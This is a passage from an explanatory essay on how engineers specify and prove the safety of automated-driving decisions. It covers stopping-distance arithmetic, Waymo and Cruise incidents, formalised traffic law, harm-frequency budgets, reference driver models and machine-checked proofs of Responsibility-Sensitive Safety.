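$$v_{\text{hit}}=\sqrt{v^2-2b\,(D-v\,t_r)}$$

| Speed and brakes | Stopping distance | Outcome at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, full braking | 8.5 m | Stops 3.5 m short |
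| 40 km/h, full braking | 13.3 m | Hits at 16 km/h |
| 50 km/h, full braking | 19.0 m | Hits at 38 km/h |
| 30 km/h, half braking (4 m/s²) | 12.8 m | Hits at 9 km/h |

Neither the car at 30 km/h nor the one at 50 km/h with full braking has a fault. Both detect the pedestrian at the same moment and brake equally hard. The planner made the decision that matters several seconds earlier, when it chose a speed for passing the vans with no pedestrian in sight. An investigator who looked only at the last second of the faster car's drive would find no error in its emergency braking.

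The car in the last row has lost half its braking power, a serious fault, yet it hits the pedestrian far more gently than the healthy car does at 50 km/h. If its planner knew about the weak brakes and drove at 28.8 km/h, it would stop in exactly 12 metres. Warg and colleagues argue more generally that an automated car needs no fixed level of braking to be safe, provided the planner knows what the brakes can currently do and drives accordingly.

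Exposure also rises with speed. The dangerous situation is a pedestrian appearing within the car's stopping distance, which is more than twice as long at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. If pedestrians step out without looking, at random places and times, a car travelling at 50 km/h will meet this situation more than twice as often per hour of driving as one travelling at 30 km/h.

This makes the hazard analysis circular. Engineers need the exposure rating to set requirements for the planner, but they can't rate exposure until they know how the planner drives. In an example from Warg and colleagues, a planner that normally avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort has to leave longer gaps, so it rarely needs to brake much harder than 4 m/s². An analyst could conclude that strong brakes hardly matter, but that is true only as long as the planner keeps driving this way.

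A real case like this example occurred in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo car was passing a queue of vehicles near a primary school at 17 mph (27 km/h) when a nine-year-old girl got out of one of them and ran into the road in front of the car. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo said its system had detected the girl and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026).

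The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before it. With the reaction time and braking of the example, a car at 15 mph stops in 6.2 metres, while a car at 17 mph would still be doing about 10 mph after the same distance. These figures show how much a small difference in the chosen speed can matter, though they don't reconstruct the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off hours. That is entirely a question about tactical safety, and obeying the posted limit may not be enough to show such caution.

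Engineers could avoid the circle by measuring exposure, but only for one version of the software on one set of streets. They would let the finished planner drive, count how often it gets into difficult situations and enter the result in the analysis. Waymo's school-bus problem appeared within weeks of a software change, so any figure measured in July would have been out of date by September. Exposure also varies by season and place, for example with snow or with children near a school, and a single worst-case figure would make the car needlessly slow everywhere else.

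Makers can also reduce exposure on purpose. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This probably reduced the danger immediately, although the planner was no better at deciding what to do about water.

### Every copy makes the same mistake

Duplicating hardware helps make its failure rates very low, but running two copies of a planner doesn't protect against bad decisions in the same way. Suppose a planner chooses badly in one situation out of 10,000. If a second planner erred equally often but independently, both would choose badly in about one situation out of 100 million. An identical copy with the same inputs would repeat every one of the first planner's errors.

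Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same bad decision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recorded five events on 19 April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the behaviour to the cars giving other hazards too much priority, not recognising the roadworks, or both. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but seven different people are less likely to make the same mistake on one day.

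This contrast separates software from hardware rather than tactical from functional safety, since every copy of a brake program shares its mistakes too. Engineers can also combine planners of different designs. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes such an architecture, extending the duplicate channels that carmakers already use against faults to handle functional insufficiencies as well. How much this helps depends on how different the planners are. If one in ten of the first planner's errors had a cause that both shared, such as training data without a certain kind of roadworks, both planners would err together in about one in 100,000 situations instead of one in 100 million.

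Running the same software in every car also has an advantage, because one correction can reach all of them. Waymo updated every affected car for the school-bus problem in under two weeks in November 2025. However, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). An engineer can test whether a replaced valve holds pressure, but the evidence that a corrected decision works is a falling number of incidents, which takes months to collect.

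### Nobody in the car can correct the outcome

In a conventional car, the worst motorway hazards may be rated ASIL B instead of D if the driver can be expected to control them. With no driver on board, most of the reason for the lower rating disappears, although people in other cars may still brake or swerve.

The driver's absence affects functional safety too. If an ordinary car loses half its braking power, the driver notices the soft pedal and slows down. In a driverless car, the planner has to do this, so the safety argument for a brake failure also depends on a tactical decision.

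Remote staff could in principle take over some of the driver's role. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But remote help has limits. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote team seems to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning.

A remote human assistant, meant as a safeguard, can also reverse a car's correct decision. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

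The incident is also a reason not to idealise drivers, because five other vehicles passed the same bus. But ISO 26262 allows for imperfect drivers, and researchers can measure how many would cope by testing volunteers on a track. Makers would need similar figures for remote staff, including how often they answer wrongly and how long they take. Many decisions leave no time to ask them. In the example, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would reach the pedestrian in less than a second.

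### Other people react

A test rig can feed a brake controller the same wheel speeds a thousand times, regardless of how the controller responds. People react to what a planner does, as the oncoming driver might in the left-turn example.

Engineers often test new driving software by replaying recorded traffic to it. This works well for perception, because a pedestrian in a recording remains a pedestrian whatever software processes the images. It works much less well for decisions, because recorded drivers can't react to the new planner. If the planner creeps forward, for example, an oncoming driver still holds the speed that suited the car's old behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore think engineers can validate sensing on stored data but must test planning among people who respond to the car, which is also why human learners take their driving test in real traffic.

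Simulated drivers who react would seem to solve this, and developers use them widely. The Mobileye authors' reply concerns how anyone would validate the simulator. Suppose that a planner $\pi$ crashes with probability $p$ in reality and $\hat p$ in the simulator, and that engineers have somehow shown that

$$|p-\hat p|<\varepsilon$$

for a tiny $\varepsilon$, say one in a billion. They then install a new planner $\pi'$, which very occasionally, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old planner never did this, so the simulator's designers had no reason to model how people respond to it. The simulator was accurate for $\pi$ and can still miss the new danger, which is ten times larger than $\varepsilon$.

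By this argument, a simulator's accuracy with one planner doesn't guarantee its accuracy with another, but simulators can still be useful. If the new planner differs only slightly from the old one, most people will probably react to it in much the same way, and a simulator can expose many common errors cheaply. It is weaker on very rare events, which are the ones the strictest safety targets concern.

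Engineers cannot replace predictions of how other people will react with a requirement that the car be safe whatever they do, because no car could meet it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car in the middle lane, surrounded by other cars. If one of those cars swerves into it, it has nowhere to go, and only staying off the road would have removed the risk. Any workable claim about tactical safety must therefore assume some limit on how badly other people drive. A claim about a brake controller also needs assumptions, for example about its power supply, but the carmaker can build the power supply to meet them.

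### A difference of kind or of degree

Most of these contrasts are matters of degree. ISO 26262 also relies on judgement, and its rules for software don't produce a failure rate. Warg and colleagues want to keep the aim of ISO 26262's hazard analysis, a complete set of safety goals, but replace the list of situations with limits on how often each type of accident may happen.

Khastgir and colleagues stay even closer to the standard. Their framework recalculates severity, exposure and controllability while the car is driving, and changes the car's behaviour when the combined rating gets too high. They worked this out for a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. On the street with the parked vans, such a system could raise the rating as the car approached at 50 km/h and lower it as the car slowed down. The ratings would then change with the planner's decisions, which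 would address part of the exposure problem, but the system would still need to account for people who might be hidden behind the vans.

A narrow operational design domain (ODD) makes tactical safety more like functional safety. A shuttle that travels at 10 km/h on a fenced lane stops in under two metres, and its engineers could list most of the situations it might meet. They could never complete such a list for a vehicle driving at 50 km/h in a city centre.

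Tactical safety seems to differ in kind from functional safety in one respect. An assessor of functional safety compares the car with its design, while an assessor of tactical safety has to judge the design itself. If the specification sets a speed of 50 km/h for passing parked vans, a car that passes them at that speed is working correctly, and the assessor needs some other standard to object to the speed. The SOTIF term for this problem is "insufficiency of specification", but SOTIF doesn't provide the right specification.

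Driving decisions could still be certified. If regulators and carmakers agreed on a maximum of 30 km/h past parked vans, a car passing them at 50 km/h would be departing from its design. Engineers could then test for that error as they test for a stuck valve, and perhaps prove that the planner never makes it.

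## Stating what a safe driving decision is

A proof could use the requirement "no more than 30 km/h past parked vans", but not "drive safely", because nobody can tell from those two words alone whether a particular manoeuvre is safe. Engineers have sought more precise requirements by translating traffic law into logic, limiting how often each kind of harm may happen, and requiring cars to drive at least as well as a good human driver. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a fourth approach.

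### Traffic law in formal logic

The German overtaking rule bans drivers from endangering anyone behind them when they move left, and then requires them to return to the right lane as soon as possible without obstructing the car they have just overtaken. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, turned this and similar rules into formulas that a computer can check against a car's planned path.

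The first step of the translation leaves the meaning of the words open. It uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. In outline, the first part of the overtaking rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{moves left to overtake}\ \rightarrow\ \neg\,\text{endangers anyone behind})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". At this stage, "endangers" is only a label. Rizaldi then asked legal experts what it means, and they read it as a matter of distance. When the car starts to move over, it must leave a safe distance for the car behind it in the next lane. They read "obstruct" in a similar way, and took "as soon as possible" to mean the earliest time at which the car has a safe distance from the one it has passed.

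Safe driving can be defined more broadly. Rizaldi notes that Britain's Highway Code warns that throwing litter from a car could endanger motorcyclists, but excludes such cases because they have nothing to do with planning a path.

Almost the whole rule now depends on "safe distance". The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" to avoid a crash even if the vehicle ahead brakes hard or stops without warning. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s), both can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts in half a second. If both brake fully, the rear car needs a gap of 15 metres, the distance it covers before it reacts. If the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 71 metres. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54. The word "sufficient" could describe any of these distances, so anyone writing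 the rule as a formula has to choose one. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of this research, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report that one group drew on the German rule of thumb and on court decisions when it formalised the German law.

Even once the meaning is settled, it is easy to get the formula wrong. An obvious method is to compare only where the two cars would stop, which can miss a collision that happens earlier. Suppose the front car is travelling at 72 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s², while the rear car, 22 metres behind, is travelling at 108 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay. The calculation has the rear car stopping 75 centimetres behind the front one. In fact, they collide about 2.6 seconds after the front car starts braking, while both are still moving, because the rear car starts out so much faster.

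Rizaldi therefore analyses the possible cases separately and proves the results in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The aim is a rule that is sound, meaning that a car that keeps the distance will never hit the one in front, and complete, meaning that the rule never rejects a safe gap. The proof treats the cars as points with known braking rates and a known reaction time, the same kind of assumptions that Selvaraj and colleagues make for their stopping controller.

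Many legal terms have no physical definition. Manas and colleagues describe researchers who studied hundreds of lane changes to find out how far a car usually strays sideways before it interferes with others. Another team allowed cars to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match how the limit is enforced in practice. Such choices make a rule checkable, but they replace what the law requires with what people usually do.

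Exceptions are another difficulty. In an example from the survey, a car must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle, and then only "if done with caution", which is itself vague. Engineers can rank rules in a "rulebook" so that when two conflict, the car breaks the less important one and records why. One such ranking puts ethical principles, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and traffic law above customs such as taking turns to merge. Traffic codes don't contain a full ranking, so engineers have to supply much of it.

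The main objection to this approach is that its formulas must define reasonable driving in advance, while the law lets a judge decide what was reasonable after hearing what happened. Manas and colleagues report that most research so far covers only part of the law, such as motorway driving, and that unusual combinations of events could expose gaps or conflicts. Strict obedience can also be impractical. At a four-way stop, a car that never edges forward may wait indefinitely because other drivers expect some assertiveness, yet edging forward too early can break the law. A proof that a planner obeys the formulas would still be valuable because an assessor could challenge the formulas line by line, but it would not show that a court would agree with them.

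### Budgets for harm

Warg and colleagues start from outcomes rather than rules. Their Quantitative Risk Norm divides harm into classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and gives each class a maximum frequency. It can also include classes without injuries, such as dented bodywork or frightening a pedestrian into jumping aside. Engineers then define types of incident and estimate how much each type contributes to each class. The norm is met if

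$$\sum_{k} f_{j,k}\ <\ f_j^{\max}\qquad\text{for every class } j$$

where $f_{j,k}$ is how often incidents of type $k$ cause harm of class $j$, and $f_j^{\max}$ is the limit for that class.

Suppose that in 100 million hours of driving, a car hits pedestrians or cyclists 80 times at under 10 km/h and 10 times at 10 to 70 km/h. Of the slower collisions, 70% cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Of the faster collisions, 20% cause light injuries, 60% cause moderate ones and 20% cause deaths.

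| Harm per 100 million hours | Limit | From slow collisions | From fast collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injuries | 100 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| Moderate injuries | 25 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Deaths | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are all invented, including the 70/30 split, which comes from an example by Warg and colleagues. The car meets the limits for light injuries and deaths but exceeds the limit for moderate injuries. Its engineers could cut slow collisions from 80 to 60, which would reduce moderate injuries to 24. They could instead cut fast collisions from 10 to 1, which would reduce moderate injuries to 24.6 and also prevent most of the deaths. Each type of incident then gets its own safety goal. For slow collisions, it might read: "Avoid collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at under 10 km/h, to below 60 per 100 million hours."

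The list of goals can be complete, unlike a list of driving situations. Every collision with a pedestrian happens at some speed, so if the speed bands have no gaps between them, every such collision belongs to one of the types. The same is true of collisions with cars, animals and walls. Incidents that the car causes without being involved are harder to cover completely, for example when it brakes oddly and two other cars collide behind it.

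The goals also avoid the circular hazard analysis that arises when a planner affects its own exposure. They limit the number of collisions and let engineers choose between lower speeds, longer gaps and better sensors. Collisions count toward the same limit whether a radar failed, a camera missed someone or the planner chose badly, so an assessor would no longer have to decide whether a given collision was a matter of functional or tactical safety.

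Warg and colleagues accept that their approach may look controversial, since it amounts to saying that a maker is "allowed to kill and injure these many persons" per hour. They reply that existing standards already do this implicitly, which seems right, since ISO 26262 sets hourly limits for dangerous hardware failures. They also raise a more serious problem, which is how the harm is distributed. If children were harder to avoid than adults, a maker could meet the limit for deaths with a car whose victims were all children. Society would hardly accept that, so the division into incident types is partly an ethical decision. They don't propose values for the limits, and they treat what is safe enough as an open question.

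For someone who wants a proof, the main objection is that a frequency is not a property of any single decision. No one can look at one left turn and say whether it complied with "fewer than 60 per 100 million hours". The frequency also depends on how often other people make mistakes.

In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) try to turn limits on accidents, injuries and deaths into constraints on the planner. These constraints can change during the drive, and they take account of what the car can do, the current conditions, statistics on how other people behave, and how far anyone could still control a dangerous event.

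On the street with the parked vans, for example, a car travelling at 50 km/h hit the pedestrian at 38 km/h. Suppose someone steps out like this once in a million passes on a quiet evening, but once in 10,000 passes when the nearby school lets out. If the limit for such severe collisions is one in 500,000 passes, the car may do 50 km/h in the evening but has to slow down in the afternoon. At 30 km/h, it would stop in time.

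Their case study simulated a possible collision with a jaywalking pedestrian and a possible rear-end collision. Setting limits for several levels of injury improved safety in the simulations, because a planner that only counted collisions would treat a pedestrian hit at 38 km/h and a dented bumper as equally bad. It would have no reason to brake hard for the pedestrian if that made a rear-end collision just as likely.

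A proof about such a planner would have to assume a limit on how often people step into the road. Someone would have to collect statistics on this street by street and keep them up to date. A robotaxi company could do this in a few cities, but it would be much harder to do for a car sold to the public.

### The competent and careful human driver

According to UN News (2026), the UN rules of June 2026 require an automated system to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The draft, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, uses the fuller phrase "competent and careful human driver". This phrase could refer to a crash rate, a simulated driver or a way of behaving.

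In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance on the phrase, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The guidance named two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. A reference driver is a model of a human that engineers can put in the same simulated situation as the automated car. A behaviour-based approach would describe what a good driver does, such as slowing down near a school at the end of the day. A revised proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, describes the human driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they apply this comparator. They could combine approaches and would not have to treat any approach as better than the others. The UN forum for vehicle rules could adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance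 and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

This flexibility is sensible for a regulator dealing with very different vehicles and countries. It also means two manufacturers could prove quite different things and both say their car drives like a competent and careful human.

Reference drivers are the most precise way to define a safe driving decision, and regulators already have experience with them. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for level 3 systems on motorways, contains two such models. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the models identify situations in which an accident is preventable, and the automated system is expected to prevent it.

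In the first model, the driver does not respond to a car in the next lane until it strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the other car is 1.8 metres wide and drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. When the model starts to brake, the car is about 10 centimetres over the line. If the car cuts in at 1.5 metres per second instead, it is 1.25 metres over by then, because the model's reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is.

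In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each case, another car cut in sharply and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, removed the volunteer's braking and let a model drive instead. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

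The first model crashed in three events, all with the other car moving sideways relatively fast. It braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the volunteer had. The median delay was half a second. The second model, which predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger, had no crashes. It tended to brake too early, at a median of 0.7 seconds before the volunteer, and in one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

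The researchers tested the first model only on events in which a human had avoided a crash, which biases the comparison somewhat against that model. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. A larger limitation is that they studied only cut-ins in which the volunteer braked without steering, while Regulation 157 also applies the models to two other kinds of situation.

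If the reference driver reacts too slowly, an automated car can pass the test and still crash where ordinary people would not. A reference driver that is too cautious can class a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it, which makes the test stricter than the rule it is meant to represent. Olleja and colleagues conclude that regulators need substantially better models if they use them at all.

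*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes learning a reference driver from a large set of human driving data, partly because existing reference models follow written rules and handle only one to three road users. A learned driver would probably react more like a person at a busy junction. But the requirement would then be a trained model that no one could read, and proving that a planner met it would require proving something about both the planner and the reference driver.

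The crash-rate reading has a different difficulty, because someone must choose which human drivers to compare the car with. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather with the average American driver, who has a 12-year-old car, sometimes drives in snow, and is sometimes drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. A maker that ignored road type could make its car look about five times safer just by choosing where it drives.

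They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The automated driver might then be worse than a human in the same car, even though the statistics look good.

### Why a low total is not enough

Even if someone solved all of these problems and showed that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers, Koopman and Widen would not accept this as sufficient. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If human drivers killed 1,000 people, 150 of them on foot, the new cars would kill 500, 300 of them on foot. Fewer people would die overall, but the technology would make people in cars safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

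Traffic violations raise a similar problem. A car that rolled slowly through stop signs might avoid some rear-end collisions and so reduce harm overall. But if it hit a pedestrian it had not detected, having prevented other collisions would not be a legal excuse. Courts judge human drivers on the particular case, and a good record affects the penalty at most.

Some harm does not appear in crash statistics. By the time Koopman and Widen wrote, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Some of these cars had stopped because they could not handle a situation, which protected them from a collision but blocked and delayed fire engines.

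They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would be a low total risk, and others could limit the risk to particular groups or forbid particular behaviour. One of their examples is a rule that a car must pull out of the way when a fire engine with its lights on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. A system would be "acceptable" if a safety case showed that it met all of the constraints.

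Koopman and Widen also don't want makers to discount crashes that were legally someone else's fault. In an example based on a robotaxi crash, an automated car turns left at night across the path of a speeding vehicle. The automated car predicts that the other vehicle will slow down and turn off, because its lane is marked for turning only. The other vehicle keeps coming, and the automated car stops in front of it. The speeding driver may be mostly to blame, but the automated car could have avoided the crash by waiting a few seconds. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to do better than human drivers both on crashes they cause and on crashes overall.

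Constraints can lead to more deaths. If a regulator kept the imaginary technology off the road, 500 more people would die each year, and it is not clear why the pedestrians' objection should outweigh theirs. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that constraints may reduce the total benefit. Much of their case is a prediction that the public will reject cars that harm vulnerable people or break the law, which they support mostly with examples rather than evidence. But regulators rarely have to choose between accepting a pattern of harm and banning the technology, since makers can usually change the software that causes it.

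Constraints are more practical to prove than a total because engineers can check one, such as "pull over for a fire engine", in a single situation, as long as the car recognises the fire engine. They would still have to rank constraints that conflict, as they do with traffic laws.

### When a collision cannot be avoided

A planner may reach a point where every available path leads to a collision. A German government ethics commission addressed such cases in 2017. According to Koopman and Widen's summary of its report, the commission held that software must not weigh one life against another and that a car must not sacrifice a bystander to save its occupants. The commission also accepted that reducing the number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justifiable, so its position is incomplete.

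Koopman and Widen suggest a simple interim rule. The car normally tries to avoid harming anyone. Once it judges that it is reasonably likely to harm someone, it may choose only manoeuvres that harm nobody new. If $p_0$ is the current plan and $H(p)$ is the set of people whom plan $p$ would harm, the rule is

$$H(p)\subseteq H(p_0)$$

A car heading for a tree may brake or steer to reduce the impact, but it must not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers.

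The rule is precise and does not require estimating what anyone's life is worth, but its result depends heavily on the direction the car happens to be travelling. If the car is heading for the pedestrian and could swerve into the tree, the rule forbids the swerve because the passengers would be new victims. That fits badly with the commission's wish to protect people who gain nothing from the automated car. Koopman and Widen say the rule is probably not the best possible one, but defend it as workable until people agree on something better. The rule also relies on the car's predictions of who will be hurt, which may be poor in the half-second before a crash.

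They expect such dilemmas to be a small fraction of crashes. Many can also be prevented by acting earlier. Warg and colleagues consider an automatic emergency brake in a car with a pedestrian in front and a heavy lorry close behind. No obvious specification for the brake avoids both collisions. An automated driving system (ADS) controls the car for the whole journey, so engineers can require it to slow down before it reaches a place where someone might step out, while the lorry driver still has time to react.

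## Proofs about driving rules: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers who require a car to slow down in time have to define how early that is. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes such requirements precise with formulas for safe distances and a fixed response for a car that gets too close. Several other groups have since tried to rebuild its proofs with computer tools, and some found mistakes.

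### Five rules and a limited aim

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by driving billions of test miles. They started from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. When changing lanes, do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to give way.
4. Be careful where other road users may be hidden.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

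The rules are an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In practice, drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others might do, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to match how people understand the law without making cars so timid that they block traffic. It therefore excludes, for example, a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed. It is also meant to let engineers check a decision when the car makes it, without working out whether a harmless-looking move might lead to a crash much later.

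RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision. It doesn't aim to keep the car out of every collision, because no car can be safe regardless of what others do. In RSS, road users are responsible for a crash if they failed to make the "proper response" after the situation became dangerous. Rule 5 adds that if another driver isn't responding properly, the automated car must brake or swerve to avoid the crash, as long as it still meets its obligations to everyone else.

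### The safe following distance

The first rule leads to the best-known formula. Suppose a car follows another in a single lane, and the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking RSS allows for. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a rate $a$ during that time. It travels $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ before it brakes, and its speed rises from $v_r$ to $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, so it stops within a further $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$.

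The front car, which started at speed $v_f$, travels $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

This formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which in general can miss an earlier collision. It works here because RSS assumes $b_{\min} < b_{\max}$, so the front car slows more quickly than the rear car. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

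For example, two cars might both be travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s), with a response time of half a second, $a$ = 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124 metres while braking. The front car covers 56 metres while braking. The safe distance is therefore about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving at that speed.

If the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 124 metres. If it keeps the 83 metres given by the formula and the worst case happens, it hits the stationary front car at 57 km/h. As with the stopping controller on a wet road, the theorem is still true, but it assumed harder braking than the car could manage.

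### Why cars that keep to it do not collide

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make its proper response. For up to $\rho$ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. After that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

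The proof that this works is an induction over time. The rear car first sets off with a safe gap. No crash can happen before the gap becomes dangerous, and at that moment the gap equals the safe distance. The formula was built so that this distance leaves just enough room for the proper response. So the car either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything, and it can set off again only when the gap is safe. The same argument then applies to every later dangerous moment.

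With more than two cars, the automated car works out its proper response to each of the others separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This requires little computation, but the responses must be defined carefully so that they don't conflict. For example, if RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, a car with a queue ahead and a speeding driver behind would have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

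RSS extends the same reasoning to several lanes by adding a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. If a car drifts towards another that was driving safely beside it, both must stop moving sideways towards each other. If one car was already directly behind the other and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake.

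At junctions the formulas depend on priority. A car on a side road is at a safe distance if it can still stop before entering the main road, so drivers on the main road needn't slow down for it. A green light also gives a driver priority, but the driver must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if every road user followed all of these rules, no collisions would happen. They call this "utopia", and it requires much more than one careful car among ordinary drivers.

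### What computers have checked

The original proofs were written for human readers. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the single-lane proof in Isabelle, the proof checker that Rizaldi used for traffic law, and found serious gaps. For example, one step assumed that two braking cars cannot have collided if the front car is ahead at both the start and the end of an interval. This is false because the rear car's calculated path could pass through the front car and end up behind it again.

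The theorem turned out to be true anyway. The new proof tracks the gap that the rear car would need if it could brake with no delay,

$$d_0=\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

which is 56 metres in the example. The other 27 metres cover the response time. The proof shows that if the real gap is larger than $d_0$ at one moment, it is still larger a moment later, whatever permitted accelerations the two drivers choose. This took about 700 lines. Extending it to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more.

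Crisafulli and colleagues also proved that a shorter distance is safe if the car uses its actual acceleration in the formula instead of the maximum. For a car at a steady 108 km/h, this reduces the distance from 83 metres to 71. It also avoids some of the jerky switching between braking and accelerating.

These results depend on five stated assumptions: sensors are perfect, a car's motion depends only on the acceleration it chooses, nobody mistakes a pedestrian for a car, everyone follows the same strategy, and all cars stay in their lanes. None of these always holds on public roads.

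In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a different prover, KeYmaera X, which works with the same logic that Selvaraj and colleagues used for their stopping controller. They proved the formula safe for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two cars heading towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. If the two cars heading towards each other are each doing 36 km/h and brake at 4 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged, they need about 44 metres between them.

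They also proved that these distances are the shortest possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. An engineer who wants a shorter gap therefore has to change an assumption, as Crisafulli and colleagues did with acceleration.

Strauss and Mitsch then proved that their translation of the rules into executable Python code preserves safety. That proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They did not model tyre friction, which would require harder mathematics, and they left sideways movement for future work. The proofs don't carry over to sideways movement because a car driving forwards has to stop before it can reverse, while a car drifting left can start drifting right without stopping.

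Crisafulli and colleagues proved a sideways version for a row of cars next to each other, representing the edges of the lane as two extra cars. The proof needed 64 separate cases. They called the generalisation "very complex", although they read the original RSS paper as presenting it as straightforward.

### A turn across oncoming traffic

The left turn on the way to the hospital is harder to analyse than following a car, because either vehicle might reach the crossing point first and each may react to the other. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, studied its mirror image, a right turn in a country that drives on the left. They used a logic that their group had developed for RSS, in which statements have the form

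$$\{A\}\ \alpha\ \{B\} : S$$

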